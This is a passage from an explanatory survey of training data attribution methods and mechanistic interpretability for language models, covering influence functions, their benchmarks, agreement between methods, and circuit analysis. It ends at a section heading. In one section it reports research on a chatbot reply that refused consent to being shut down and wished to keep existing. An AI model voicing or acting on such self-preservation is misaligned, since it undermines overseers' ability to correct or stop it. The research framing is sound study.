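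So the near-perfect figures apply to fine-tuning and other short runs. Nobody has shown that exact differentiation can explain what a large language model learned over its whole pretraining. Lee and colleagues also found that ranking blocks of text by influence in one run hardly predicted their ranking in another run with a different random seed. This need not be a flaw in MAGIC, since different runs may really depend on different blocks, but a developer can learn little about the next model from one model's ranking.

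### Training on the output

The influence formula has a useful symmetry. Suppose that someone trains the finished model briefly on the query, moving the parameters by a small multiple of −H⁻¹∇q. The loss on a training example then changes by approximately the same multiple of

$$-\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla q(\hat\theta)$$

Because H is symmetric, this equals the influence of the example on the query. Researchers can therefore train on the output and observe the effect on the training examples. In 2024, Ko and colleagues proposed that this also works in practice, an idea they called the mirrored influence hypothesis.

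Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, apply the idea in both directions. Their method, DABGO, starts with a text that the model has generated and makes two copies of the model. It trains one copy towards the text for ten steps, making the text more probable, and the other away from it for ten steps. In both cases it takes smaller steps for parameters that matter more to the training data as a whole. It then computes the loss of every training passage under both copies and ranks the passages by the absolute difference:

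$$\text{score}(z) = \big|L(z, \theta_{\text{towards}}) - L(z, \theta_{\text{away}})\big|$$

Berdoz and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia abstracts. When it described ancient Rome as "centered on the city of Rome", the top-ranked passage contained the same phrase. DABGO can also highlight the words within a passage whose probability changed most. It needs only the losses of individual training examples, not their gradients. But the absolute value discards the sign, so a travel guide that made "Canberra" less likely could rank as high as an encyclopaedia entry that made it more likely.

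To compare DABGO with other methods, Berdoz and colleagues took one training step on the passages each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. With the top ten Wikipedia passages, the change was 78% for DABGO, 57% for the word-matching formula BM25 and 9% for TrackStar. BM25 did better when they used only the top passage. The test favours methods like DABGO, which also measure how a few training steps on one text affect another. In addition, TrackStar ran without part of its curvature estimate.

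A smaller retraining experiment is more convincing. For four generated texts, Berdoz and colleagues removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch. Removing the passages ranked highest by DABGO raised the loss on the generated text more than removing those ranked highest by the other methods. The models were small, used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on at most 230 million tokens. Each query also takes two passes over the whole training set, which is impractical for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

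### Software and scale in 2026

Researchers no longer have to program most of these methods themselves. Quirke and colleagues' library, Bergson, includes the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. They tested it by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retraining 400 models. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. They advise choosing the method closest to full differentiation that the available compute allows.

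The choice of method also depends on what developers have released. Llama and Qwen come without intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can apply SOURCE and MAGIC only to fine-tuning they carry out themselves. Quirke and colleagues did this with MAGIC, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly related to biosecurity. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest MAGIC scores and retrained, the loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

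Liu and colleagues' library, dattri-LLM, scales EK-FAC with projected gradients to a 110-billion-parameter model on four H200 GPUs, but the benchmark scored a tiny training set of 512 sequences of 512 tokens each. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the library processed about 84 sequences per second. At that rate, the 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens of Olmo 3 would take more than four years on the same four GPUs, or roughly 16 days on 400. A well-funded laboratory could do that, especially if it spread the cost over many queries.

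The library also supports the AdamW version of trajectory attribution, which Liu and colleagues ran on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Their training set was also small, at 512 sequences of 128 tokens. The table gives the scales of runs by the developers of the methods and libraries, which rarely combine a large model with a large training set.

| Method | What it needs | What it approximates | Reported scale |
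|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence function | Final model; gradients of examples and query | Local response to an example's weight, with simplified curvature | 52 billion parameters and a fraction of the pretraining data; 110 billion parameters and 512 sequences |
| TRAK | Projected gradients from one or more models or checkpoints | Effect of removal in a linear model of the network | Fine-tuning of a 2-billion-parameter model |
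| LoGra | Final model; separately projected activations and output derivatives | Influence function in a smaller space | 110 billion parameters and 512 sequences, using the same kind of projection in dattri-LLM |
| TrackStar | Final model; projected and normalised gradients | Relative influence, for ranking | 7 billion parameters, with documents from Dolma 3 |
| TracIn | Gradients at several checkpoints | Sum of changes during the example's own steps | 110 billion parameters and 512 sequences, with a single checkpoint |
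| SOURCE | Several checkpoints, with gradients and curvature for each | Effect of removal, with constant curvature within segments | Fine-tuning of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) |
| AdamW-influence | Gradients and optimizer states from the whole run | Effect of leaving an example out of one update | 7 billion parameters and 512 sequences |
| MAGIC | The whole run, in a form the program can replay | Effect of removal, from the exact derivative | Fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 130 million tokens |
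| DABGO | Final model; losses of all examples under two altered copies | Size of the influence, without its sign | GPT-2-style models and up to 230 million tokens |

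## What data attribution finds in language models, and how far to trust it

Researchers who apply these methods to a language model usually rank many passages by estimated influence and then read the highest-ranked ones. Grosse and colleagues did this in 2023, using EK-FAC on pretrained models of four sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Current models are much larger, so these results are dated, but most later work still builds on them.

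### Influential passages in small and large models

One of Grosse and colleagues' queries came from a conversation in which a user told a chatbot that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The chatbot replied that it did not consent and would prefer to continue existing and learning. The reply could be pieced together from training passages, or it could draw on something more general in the training data about characters who face death. The text is compatible with both explanations, so they looked for the passages that had influenced it.

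In the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One described Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and another was about an Israeli governing coalition. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the query but had a related theme. The first was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, asks why the crew cannot stay, and the second was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. A separate search, limited to passages that TF-IDF had preselected for shared words, ranked a dialogue between the body parts of a chronically ill person highest.

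Grosse and colleagues saw the same change with scale in programming, mathematical reasoning and queries that crossed languages. They concluded that models play roles mostly by imitating examples in the training data rather than by sophisticated planning. The shutdown query is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply but the researchers calculated influence on the pretrained model. The examples used in fine-tuning therefore could not appear in the list, even if they mattered most.

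Grosse and colleagues found that estimated influence roughly followed a power law, with a few passages scoring far above the rest. They also found that influence was spread over many passages, and that typical outputs did not come from memorising a handful. These findings are compatible if, for example, the number of passages above an influence threshold quadruples whenever the threshold halves. The total influence of those passages then doubles, so each new band of weaker passages adds as much as all the stronger ones together. Someone who reads only the top ten passages therefore sees only a small part of what influenced the output.

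Most surprisingly, a passage had a substantial estimated influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Reversing them brought the influence close to zero. If this holds for "The capital of Australia is", then a document with the sentence "Australia's capital is Canberra" should influence the completion, while one with "Canberra is the capital of Australia" should have little influence. Both sentences state the same fact, but in the second the model has to predict "Canberra" before "Australia" appears.

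### Passages that state a fact and passages that influence the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then searched the entire set with TrackStar, a method they developed to rank every passage for every query. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

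Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, which matches words, and with Gecko, which compares texts by numerical representations of their meaning. Their queries were 5,415 facts written as incomplete sentences, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They used a second language model to judge whether each of the ten highest-ranked passages for a fact supported it. To measure a passage's influence, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

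| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in probability after one step (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 |
| Gradient products without normalisation or curvature | 1.5% | +0.04 |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer two and a half times as much. It is unlikely that this happened because BM25 picked poor statements of the facts. In a second experiment, Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in which the relevant facts were already labelled. Training on a sentence labelled as stating the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

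For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of the influential passages stated the fact. Another 40% or so mentioned at least part of one of the two names involved. For a query about the country where the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For a query about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam, from which one could guess the language. Chang and colleagues suggest that many such passages make a name or a type of answer more likely in general. A few passages were plainly irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for a query about the city where Cadillac was founded.

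They also traced 1,592 answers that had been marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, the list included a passage that supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also right. For example, the model completed "Ricky Gervais works as" with "actor" where the answer key had "comedian", and the top passage called him an actor. Such cases can help maintainers correct the answer key.

The test of influence, however, favours TrackStar over BM25. TrackStar ranks passages by gradients from the finished model, and the test's extra training step on that model follows much the same gradients. The test also measures what a passage would add now, which can differ from what it contributed during training. Chang and colleagues found fewer supporting passages in the lists for the most common facts, and suspect that the model learned these facts early, after which their gradients became small. For "Canberra",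 for example, an encyclopaedia entry could rank low because the model had already learned the fact it contains.

The gap between support and influence is probably real, but its size depends on the test. It narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, at least in the sense that TrackStar's top passages more often stated the fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar result for larger models. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents that supported a fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

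### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

People tend to draw three conclusions from a list of influential passages. The first is that the passages are in the right order, and the second is that removing them would change the output by about the estimated amount. The third comes from reading the top passages, noticing what they have in common, and assuming that this is what mattered. One of these conclusions can be right even if the others are wrong.

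Doubts about the size claim are older than influence functions for large language models. Several groups had found that the estimates matched retraining poorly in neural networks, and Juhan Bae and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They divided the mismatch into five parts, three of which accounted for nearly all of it, according to Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points*. Those three arise because retraining starts from fresh parameters while the estimate starts from the trained ones, because damping holds the parameters near their old values, and because the formula wrongly assumes that training reached a minimum. The other two parts, the linear approximation and the error in inverting the curvature matrix, were orders of magnitude smaller.

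Bae and colleagues therefore asked which question the formula does answer. It approximates the result of minimising a different objective, which defines the proximal Bregman response function mentioned earlier. Grosse and colleagues write it as

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(h(\theta, x_i),\, h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

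Here $\theta^s$ is the final parameters and $h(\theta, x_i)$ is the model's output on training example i. The first term measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones, using a distance D derived from the loss. The second changes the weight of the example z, and the third penalises movement of the parameters. When ε is negative, minimising the objective makes the model worse on z while keeping its other behaviour close to what it was. This is closer to making a trained model forget a document than to training one without it.

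Fitting a mean shows how the two can differ. Suppose the training set contains the numbers 1, 2 and 6, a hundred times each, and the loss is again half the squared error. Starting from θ = 0, two steps of gradient descent on the average loss with a learning rate of 0.5 bring θ to 2.25, short of the mean of 3. The table compares the estimate, without damping, with the result of repeating the two steps on the 299 numbers left after one is removed.

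| One number removed | Estimated change in θ | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0042 | +0.0050 |
| 2 | +0.0008 | +0.0025 |
| 6 | −0.0125 | −0.0075 |

The new objective gives almost exactly the estimates in the middle column, so the linear approximation does not cause the error. The error arises because the estimate is measured from 2.25, where a 6 still exerts a strong pull, while two steps of training had only partly responded to it. More data would not reduce the error, because the estimates and the real changes shrink together.

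The order in the table is right, but it won't always be. If the training set also contained a 2.6, removing it would raise the mean and hence the retrained θ, but the influence function would predict a fall because 2.6 is above 2.25. The result of Bae and colleagues therefore casts doubt mainly on the predicted sizes of the effects, though for a model that stopped well short of a minimum, the signs and ranking can also be wrong. Random differences between training runs, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues blame for poor agreement with retraining, are a further source of error.

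It also changes what a successful check means. Grosse and colleagues judged EK-FAC by the new objective, and they say they did not examine how well that objective captures what happens in training.

### How errors grow over a training run

Trajectory methods do not assume that training reached a minimum of the loss, but they have other errors. Deng and colleagues measured these by removing one example from one update at a time, completing the run with everything else unchanged, and comparing the effect with the estimate. They tested a small classifier of handwritten digits. After they adapted the formula to AdamW, most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation, and hardware rounding contributed little.

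The linear approximation matters more for examples the model trained on earlier. For examples used shortly before the end of training, the corrected method ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. The ranking got worse the earlier the examples were used, and it declined faster at higher learning rates. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate (0.0000005) and 0.28 at the highest (0.000006).

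These results weaken both the claim about size and the ranking, especially for examples from early in a long run. Olmo 3's pretraining was far longer, and its peak learning rate was fifty times the higher of those two rates. Learning rates are not strictly comparable between models, and Deng and colleagues tested nothing on that scale. Still, a first-order formula seems unlikely to correctly rank a document about Canberra from the first week of pretraining.

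For two small image classifiers, a formula that uses only quantities from the original run predicted where the errors would be large. Its estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the real errors. A researcher could use something like it to discard the least reliable scores.

The same analysis has a practical use in choosing training data. Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples by their estimated effect a few training steps later, and varied the number of steps, or horizon. A longer horizon captures more of an example's effect but also adds more error. On handwritten digits, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Short horizons matched or beat scores computed over the entire run in all four of their settings. A short-range estimate may therefore be enough for choosing better data, but it does not explain why the finished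 model gives a certain answer.

### How far different methods agree

Checking whether different methods produce the same ranking takes less compute than testing a ranking by retraining. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's own activations, representations from separate text-embedding models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five data sets, and used every method to score 1,000 random documents per model.

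Methods of different kinds agreed poorly across models and data sets. This is not very surprising, since BM25 does not estimate how a model would behave without a given document in its training data. The disagreement between gradient-based methods is more troubling. Schoenegger and Roth report a negligible rank correlation between scores from plain gradient similarity and scores that include curvature, although people use both to estimate influence.

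Disagreement between two methods limits how accurate they can both be, though agreement would not show that either is right. If two rankings are uncorrelated, they cannot both have a correlation above 0.71 with the true ranking. If each had a correlation of 0.9 with the true ranking, they would have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. So if plain gradients and curvature-corrected gradients really give unrelated rankings for a query, at least one of them is a mediocre measure of influence.

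Schoenegger and Roth offer a milder interpretation, that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more even when their full rankings differ. In a second test, they took pairs of documents and trained a simple classifier to predict, from one method's scores, which document another method would rank higher. The predictions were fairly accurate for gradient-based methods.

That inference is doubtful, because a complete ranking is nothing more than the set of its pairwise comparisons. If two rankings agree on a fraction q of all pairs, then Kendall's rank correlation, one of the measures that Schoenegger and Roth used, is

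$$\tau = 2q - 1$$

A correlation near zero means the two rankings agree on about half the pairs, which is no better than chance. But the classifier had a separate weight for each query, which could be negative, so it could predict one ranking perfectly from its reverse. High accuracy together with an average correlation near zero suggests that the two methods give similar orders for some queries and nearly opposite orders for others. If so, a researcher can trust both methods to find the documents at the extremes of a ranking, but not to tell which of them belong at the top and which at the bottom.

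Reading the documents that each method treats as similar also showed that they can match on features other than topic. BM25 often matched documents because they had the same prompt template, such as an instruction to adopt a persona. Gradients and activations tended to group documents by the kind of response. Some groups contained both refusals of unsafe requests and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, which have no topic in common. The test as a whole weakens the ranking claim, and these examples show that documents may be at the top of a list for reasons unrelated to their subject matter.

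### High scores and the property in question

The words, names, narrative style or direct speech in the top-ranked passages for the shutdown query might also explain their high scores. Grosse and colleagues picked out the desire to survive because it made sense to them as readers, and nobody has tested this interpretation by retraining the 52-billion-parameter model without stories about survival.

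To address this problem, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed from the training data every sentence they could find with that property. They then trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, and kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered for those queries, so the experiment tests whether influence functions rank those sentences at the top.

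The models had the architecture of GPT-2 and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. There were four grammatical properties:

- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", as opposed to "The boy hurt herself")
- words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation
- "there are" followed by a quantifier ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars")
- restrictions on the order of words in questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?")

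The filter worked well for most of these. For example, on sentences with words like "anymore", the largest model preferred the correct version in 86% of pairs, and its filtered counterpart did so in 54%. Guessing would give 50%.

Sindlinger and colleagues then ranked 5 million sentences with plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. They subtracted each sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one, much like asking why a model answered "Canberra" rather than "Sydney". For "there are", up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the property. The figure was at most 51% for question order and for words like "anymore", and at most 30% for reflexives. BM25 reached 100% for reflexives because the sentences contain the same pronoun.

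Many of the other top sentences were more loosely related to the property. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but pairs "boy" with a masculine pronoun. Without the subtraction, the rankings for reflexives and for words like "anymore" were much less informative. A researcher who scores only the output may therefore get sentences that resemble it in some other respect. To make the comparison, she has to create an incorrect version of the output.

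Results for facts were worse. Sindlinger and colleagues used statements that link two names, such as Paris and France, and removed the sentences that contained both. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was too common. In a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten sentences contained both names. With K-FAC, 66% contained just one. Chang and colleagues similarly found that many influential passages in a much larger model mentioned only part of a name.

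The ranking may still be right, because a model may need many sentences about Paris before it can use the few that link Paris to France, just as the model in the bridge example needed both documents. Some sentences with a single name were also among those removed, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not count them as hits. However, the experiment does weaken what can be concluded from the top examples, since the model did not necessarily learn the capital of France from them just because most of them mention Paris.

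About 22% of the top sentences for facts had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." This counts against the ranking itself. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute it to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name great weight when the sentence has few other words. TrackStar uses this scaling to keep documents with large gradients, which are often long and irrelevant, from ranking first.

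Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment was limited to a single random seed and at most about a thousandth as many training tokens as Olmo 3. The filter was also of little use for facts. Removing the relevant sentences reduced accuracy on facts well represented in Wikipedia by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%, and only 261 facts met the conditions for a query. Models often guess a fact correctly from other evidence, so it is hard to tell which sentences taught it.

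### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting influential examples

If a ranking is right, removing the top examples should change the output more than removing random ones. Zhe Li, Wei Zhao, Yige Li and Jun Sun tested influence functions in *Do influence functions work on large language models?* (2025), with largely negative results. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, summarise the finding as follows: examples chosen by influence functions often had little advantage over random ones when developers removed them or gave them more weight. Dohun Lee, J Rosser, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda reached a similar conclusion in 2026. Such results cast doubt on both the ranking and the claimed size of the effect, because this kind of test can't distinguish a wrong order from a negligible effect.

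In Quirke and colleagues' biosecurity experiment, however, removing the tokens with the highest MAGIC scores affected the loss about twenty times as much as removing random tokens did. MAGIC's derivative predicts the loss, but a developer who wants to know why a chatbot refuses a request cares about the chatbot's behavior, which a small change in loss may not alter.

Luo and colleagues replied by changing the intervention. They studied abstention, a model's tendency to say it cannot answer when a question has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen abstention ("helpful") and the 2.5% that should most weaken it ("harmful"). A typical helpful example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the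 grounds that she is fictional.

They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. After each change, they retrained from the same starting point with the data in the same order, and compared the result with that of making the same change to random examples.

Deleting and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights produced no consistent pattern either. Rewriting worked much better. The smallest model originally abstained on 35% of unanswerable questions. This rose to 39% after Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples as abstentions, and to 43% after they rewrote the helpful ones.

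They repeated the experiment with refusals of unsafe requests in OLMo2-7B. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, and the unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | "Helpful" | "Harmful" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
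| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

In the second row, doubling the helpful examples made the model slightly less safe and doubling the harmful ones made it slightly safer, which is the opposite of what the influence scores predict. In the last row, rewriting the helpful examples cut the score by 0.425. Rewriting random examples cut it by 0.210, so about half of the drop did not depend on using influence functions to choose the examples.

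Luo and colleagues argue that influence functions identify good training examples to intervene on, but that changing an example's weight doesn't take advantage of this. Their argument is reasonable as advice to developers. In tests on the smallest model, rewriting examples chosen by influence had a larger and more lasting effect than rewriting examples chosen by TRAK, by gradient similarity or at random.

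Luo and colleagues defend influence functions against Li and his co-authors, but their experiments are consistent with the negative result on the scores' intended purpose, which is to predict the effect of changing an example's weight. The experiments weaken the claim that the scores predict the size of that effect, and also the distinction between helpful and harmful examples. Choosing examples to rewrite by the largest scores in either direction worked about as well as taking the sign into account. The experiments still support the more modest claim that examples with extreme scores tend to be relevant to the behaviour. Luo and colleagues confirmed this separately by measuring how strongly the activations for each prompt indicated an unanswerable question. Examples from both ends of the ranking scored well above the training-data average on this measure.

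Rewriting responses in the fine-tuning data shows what the model would do if certain prompts had come with other responses. But a user who asks why a chatbot refused wants to know whether the original responses caused the refusal. Testing that requires removing them, and removing them had very little effect. The scores may be wrong, or many other fine-tuning examples may teach the same behaviour, as when a thousand documents state the same fact. Deleting increasingly large groups of top-ranked examples until the behaviour changes, and comparing the number needed with the number for random groups, would help distinguish these explanations.

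## What it takes to explain a mechanism

Researchers find out why a model gives an output by changing the training data, or by estimating what would happen if they did. To find out how a model produces an output, such as "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is", they instead change the activations or weights of the trained model.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations, and their organisation. A *mechanistic explanation* describes all three. A list of the attention heads that matter for the output "Canberra" gives only the parts. An explanation would add that one head moves information about Australia to the last position, and that it does so in an earlier layer than the MLP block that uses the information.

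A description can be accurate without being an explanation. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could write out a whole language model as a single mathematical function. The function would be correct in every detail, but it would not help a reader understand why the model behaves as it does in a particular context.

### Competing definitions of "mechanistic"

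Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from the heatmaps that were then the usual way to explain image classifiers. People now use it much more loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses. In the two cultural ones, some people call work mechanistic if it comes from a particular community with roots in AI safety, and others apply the word to all interpretability research.

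Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical definition requires a claim about causes inside the network. It excludes experiments that only compare inputs with outputs, and work that finds a correlation between activations and some property of the text without showing that the activations affect the output. Their broad technical definition admits any study of a model's internals, so it excludes only the experiments that compare inputs with outputs. Some researchers want a stricter definition, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most early work in the field.

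Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions:

- *Model-level*: the explanation is about the network itself. Reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes out does not count, because that explains the larger system of network, prompts and sampling.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network. A rule of thumb that predicts outputs well may not.
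- *Causal-mechanistic*: it follows a chain of causes without gaps. Correlations, general laws and statements about what a component is for are not enough.
- *Falsifiable*: some observation could show that it is wrong.

Probing shows how these definitions differ. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a model's activations. Training a probe counts as mechanistic under the broad technical definition. It does not count under the narrow or end-to-end definitions, or under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions, because a probe does not show that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples, since the ripples carry information about the word but the pond does not use that information.

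Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two senses of a faithful explanation. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. Rai and colleagues' circuit scores, for instance, measure behavioural faithfulness.

### From a behaviour to a tested algorithm

Explaining a mechanism starts with a specific behaviour and a contrast. "The model can name capitals" is too vague to investigate, but a researcher can compare the prompts "The capital of Australia is" and "The capital of Kenya is", recording the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Nairobi" for each. Components that make the model output any city name affect both logits about equally, so their effects mostly cancel in the subtraction.

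The next step is to locate the components that matter. The simplest way is *ablation*, in which the researcher disables a component and records how the output changes. The researcher does this by setting the component's activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on another prompt. A large drop in performance shows that the component was needed, but gives little information about what it contributed, especially because a single neuron often helps represent several unrelated things.

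*Activation patching* is more specific. Millière and Buckner describe it in three steps, which look like this for the capitals:

1. Run the model on the Australia prompt and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the Kenya prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the Kenya prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one from the Australia prompt.

If the model now leans towards "Canberra", that component carried information about the country and later parts of the network used it. With d for the difference between the two logits, the share of the original difference that the patch restores is

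$$r = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{Kenya}}}{d_{\text{Australia}} - d_{\text{Kenya}}}$$

Suppose d is 6 on the Australia prompt and −6 on the Kenya prompt, and patching one head raises it from −6 to 3. Patching that head then restores 9 of the 12 units of difference between the prompts, or 75%.

A researcher who patches in only one direction can miss important heads. Suppose two heads both carry the country, and either one is enough. Patching one of them from the Australia run into the Kenya run may restore the answer, but patching one from the Kenya run into the Australia run does little damage, because the other head still carries "Australia". If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. The first case is like the two documents that state the same fact, and the second is like the two that are both needed to name the builder of the bridge.

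A component may matter only because it provides input to another component. To trace such connections, researchers patch what one component passes to a particular later component and leave its other routes unchanged. The components and connections found to affect the output form the circuit. Researchers must then propose what algorithm the circuit carries out and test that claim with interventions they didn't use to find the circuit. For example, if a head carries the country's name when the model is asked for a capital, replacing its activation with one from a prompt about Brazil should make the model output "Brasília".

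### An induction head, token by token

The best-known result of this kind is the *induction head*, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. It continues a sequence that has already occurred in the prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use this example:

"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

A model should continue with "Sally". If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the first "Aunt" is at position 5, "Sally" at position 6 and the second "Aunt" at position 14.

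An attention head computes its weights by comparing a list of numbers from the current position, the *query*, with a list from each position so far, the *key*. A closer match gets a higher score s, and the scores become weights that add up to 1:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The circuit uses two heads in different layers.

The earlier one is a *previous-token head*. At every position, it attends to the previous token and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. At position 6, the stream then contains the information that the current token is "Sally" and the previous one was "Aunt".

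The later head is the induction head. At position 14, its query matches positions whose preceding token was "Aunt". Suppose the match, at position 6, has a score of 6 and the other 13 positions each have a score of 0. The attention weight on position 6 is then $e^6/(e^6 + 13)$, or about 0.97.

| Position | Token | Preceding token, added by the earlier head | Weight from the induction head at position 14 |
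|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Aunt | visiting | 0.002 |
| 6 | Sally | Aunt | 0.97 |
| 7 | . | Sally | 0.002 |
| 14 | Aunt | , | 0.002 |

The induction head copies "Sally" from position 6 into the residual stream at position 14, and the last stage of the network turns this into a higher logit for "Sally".

Here the explanation depends mostly on the organisation of the heads. Without the earlier head, nothing at position 6 would indicate that "Aunt" came just before, and the later head would have nothing to match. A head that searched for "Aunt" itself would find position 5 and copy the wrong word.

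The account also makes predictions that could fail. Disabling the previous-token head should spread the induction head's attention over many positions. Changing the record at position 6 from "Aunt" to "Uncle" should stop the model from continuing "Aunt" with "Sally". Since the two heads carry out the same steps whatever the tokens are, the circuit should also work for an invented name that never occurred in training. Millière and Buckner emphasise this last point because it distinguishes the circuit from a memorised list of words that tend to follow each other.

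This explanation still has gaps. If the prompt also mentions an Aunt Ruth, two positions match, and the simple account does not determine which name the model predicts. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that, under the strict end-to-end definition, induction heads are only one component of an explanation. A full explanation would also have to show how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to an earlier token to predicting it.

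### Sparse features

Heads and neurons are often poor units for an explanation, though they are convenient because the architecture supplies them. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they activate for several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns.

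Researchers use *sparse features* to try to separate the concepts again. They train a second, much wider network to reproduce the model's activations, with a penalty that keeps almost all of its units at zero for any one token. The units that remain active are the features, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "a word that starts with D".

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use a version called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features takes input from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. In symbols, the features at layer ℓ are

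$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

and the reproduced output of the MLP block at that layer is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here x is the residual stream, the transcoder learns the matrices W, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the real MLP output, plus the penalty on active features.

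The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%, with 88 features active per token.

Features have no single natural size. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specific features. The researchers therefore group related features by hand into *supernodes*, so the parts in their explanations depend partly on human judgement.

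### Reading and checking an attribution graph

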